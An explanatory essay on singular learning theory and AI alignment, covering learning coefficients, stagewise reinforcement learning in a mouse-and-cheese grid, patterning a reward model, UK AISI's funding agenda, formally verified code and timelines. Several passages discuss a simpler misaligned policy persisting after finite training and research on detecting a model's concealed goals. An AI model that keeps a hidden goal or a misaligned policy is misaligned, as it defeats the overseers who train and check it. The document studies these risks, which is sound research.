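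A low λ thus marks a simple solution, one that a large region of settings can express. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains that a Bayesian learner with n examples favours the region with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · ln n,

where L is the average loss of the best solution there. With few examples the second term matters more, so a simple solution can beat a more accurate one. As n grows, the accurate one takes over, often abruptly. The same coefficient determines how well the learner does on new data from the same source, since its expected extra loss is about λ/n. The number of parameters doesn't appear, which helps to explain why huge networks generalize. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connects λ to the length of the shortest useful description of a network, the quantity that the compression bounds for language models rely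 on.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended this formula to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret. The theorem requires that no run earn more than the optimal value from its starting point. This holds, for instance, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy.

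A test of the theory's predictions used networks trained to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner far more often than anywhere else. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it could do so on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each change. The average estimate of λ over 25 networks rose from 28 to 126 and then to 329, though estimates for individual networks varied widely.

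The better policy's λ is higher by 203, so the formula also implies that it overtakes the corner-seeking policy when n/ln n equals 203 divided by the difference in regret. This takes about 20,000 episodes if heading for the corner adds 0.1 to the regret per episode, and about 3 million if it adds 0.001.

An agent can therefore keep a simple policy with a rare flaw for a long time, and if training stops during that period, the flaw remains. Elliott and colleagues point out that alignment proofs typically assume near-convergence to an optimal policy. In their theory, a misaligned policy can prevail over the aligned one after any fixed amount of training if it is sufficiently simpler. This qualifies Kosoy's reply to Byrnes. The ideal learner's regret does tend to zero in this setting, but people deploy agents after a finite amount of training.

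All of this describes an idealized Bayesian learner. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights based on random batches of data. Hoogland acknowledges that the theory models this process as Bayesian and that researchers then test its predictions by experiment. The results in small models are mixed. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, recovered known scaling laws in some toy networks but found meaningful departures from the theory in others.

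Two studies from the second half of 2026 went well beyond toy networks. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, asked whether the geometry of the loss could be used to identify which parts of a language model perform a given task. They first intervened directly on Pythia-1B to work out how it matches brackets. Then they measured the loss around each of its 144 components at 154 points in training. When a component became more or less important for the task, the steepness of the loss around it tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51.

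Much of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so it is little help in identifying which component was changing, although two of their other measures did distinguish individual components. Steepness is also a standard statistic that doesn't require singular learning theory. Ji and colleagues also found that, at this scale, the usual method of estimating λ moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. Keeping the weights closer to their original values makes the estimate reflect only the method's built-in assumptions.

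The other study used the theory to change a model. *Patterning* (2026) had introduced a technique for small transformers that calculates how the training data should change to produce a desired change in the trained model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters that preferred long, heavily formatted answers. They estimated how giving each training example more weight would affect the model's loss on three sets of questions from a single benchmark: those where the right answer had the style the model preferred, those where the wrong answer did, and those where both answers had the same style. They then solved for the weights that should produce the change they wanted, and retrained the model.

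Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where style pointed to the wrong answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it pointed to the right one, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This was roughly the aim, since a model that ignores style should lose its advantage on questions where style helps. The weights also worked for models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family. But the retrained model did much worse on harmless questions in the safety category, which the researchers traced to a small group of training examples only afterwards. The method approximately predicts the effect of small changes in the data, but no theorem limits what else retraining may change.

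### The UK programme

UK AISI includes many of these questions in its learning-theory agenda. It asks whether learning coefficients measured during training can predict when a model becomes more or less honest. It also asks whether some measurable statistic would reveal a concealed goal, and whether theorists can bound how fast further fine-tuning erodes a model's safety constraints. The institute knows of no earlier work on the last two questions.

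The institute also pays for research on such problems. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also reports that the first round funded 60 projects out of more than 800 applications. Many of the fields these projects cover are far from learning theory, including economics and cognitive science.

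One of the grants addresses the gap between Bayesian theory and real training. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method called Energy Conserving Descent, designed so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With ordinary methods, theorists have to guess which solution training will reach. If the new method works at scale, theorists could calculate how likely each kind of solution is, and perhaps steer training away from simple, misaligned ones. The method wouldn't supply a prior over environments or a regret bound, but adapting training to the theory may be easier than finding a theory that describes current training methods.

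### What verified code can add

Even if a practical algorithm had a regret bound, engineers would still have to show that their program implements the algorithm. Formal verification can do this by proving that code meets a specification, a mathematical statement of what the code should do, on every input the specification allows. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make such proofs far cheaper. He argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

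RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem presented work in which Claude turned existing random tests for 123 open-source libraries into specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. They cover the compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct.

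The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Random tests would hardly ever reach such a case, but a proof covers every input that meets its conditions, including any an attacker picks. However, these proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, and they assume a simplified model of Linux.

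For a delegating agent, verification could establish that the program always hands the decision to the advisor when some remaining hypothesis rules the action out. The proof would still have to assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that the advisor avoids traps, because verifying the program couldn't establish either.

A neural network is even harder to verify. Engineers could prove that the code multiplies matrices correctly, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody knows how to state "does not deceive its user" as a property of weights. Verification is more useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that checks whether a person has approved a command.

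A program can also match its specification while the specification is wrong about the world. Suppose a proof shows that a drug pump never delivers more than 5 milligrams an hour. If the safe limit for that drug is 5 micrograms an hour, the verified pump can deliver up to a thousand times the safe amount.

Finding the right specification can be a large part of the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and Rust* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. Given only the source code, it found 8. When the researchers also supplied the rule each program was supposed to obey, it found all 21. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must write down how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers can't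 anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. For a general-purpose assistant, such a rule would have to define what its user wants.

### Will the theory arrive in time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on the mathematical theory of agents, then turned to outreach and policy because it thought there was too little time to finish the theory. Kosoy disagreed. In the interview with Petillo, soon after her 2023 revision, she said she expected several decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk.

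That estimate looks much less reliable in late 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and a month earlier an AI model had improved one of Kosoy's regret bounds. Her preferred alignment scheme still lacks a workable definition of regret, and she plans for a toy model and then a semi-realistic one before anyone builds a real system.

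Her main reply doesn't depend on how soon dangerous AI arrives. She argues that delaying it through regulation only gives people more time, and that someone has to use that time to find a solution. This is a good reason to fund theory alongside policy, but a weak one if there is no delay.

AI may also shorten the work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge's proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The organization that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day. An alignment theorem with such a proof would still be usable, because people would need to understand only its definitions, assumptions and conclusion. They could also test whether an assumption was necessary by removing it and asking for a new proof. However, the same AI would speed up the design of more capable systems, which might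 be ready before people could settle on the right definitions.

An unfinished theory could be useful too. Kosoy points out that engineers designed deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks to estimate the long-run value of actions, by analogy with a simpler method that has a mathematical theory. Developers might similarly model a practical system on an idealized agent that provably does what its user wants. Theory can also help them anticipate a break in a trend. Watching the mouse run to the corner through thousands of training steps would have given no reason to expect the sudden change that followed, but the formula allows for such a change.

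If very powerful AI is only a few years away, this kind of reasoning by analogy is probably the most developers can expect from the theory.
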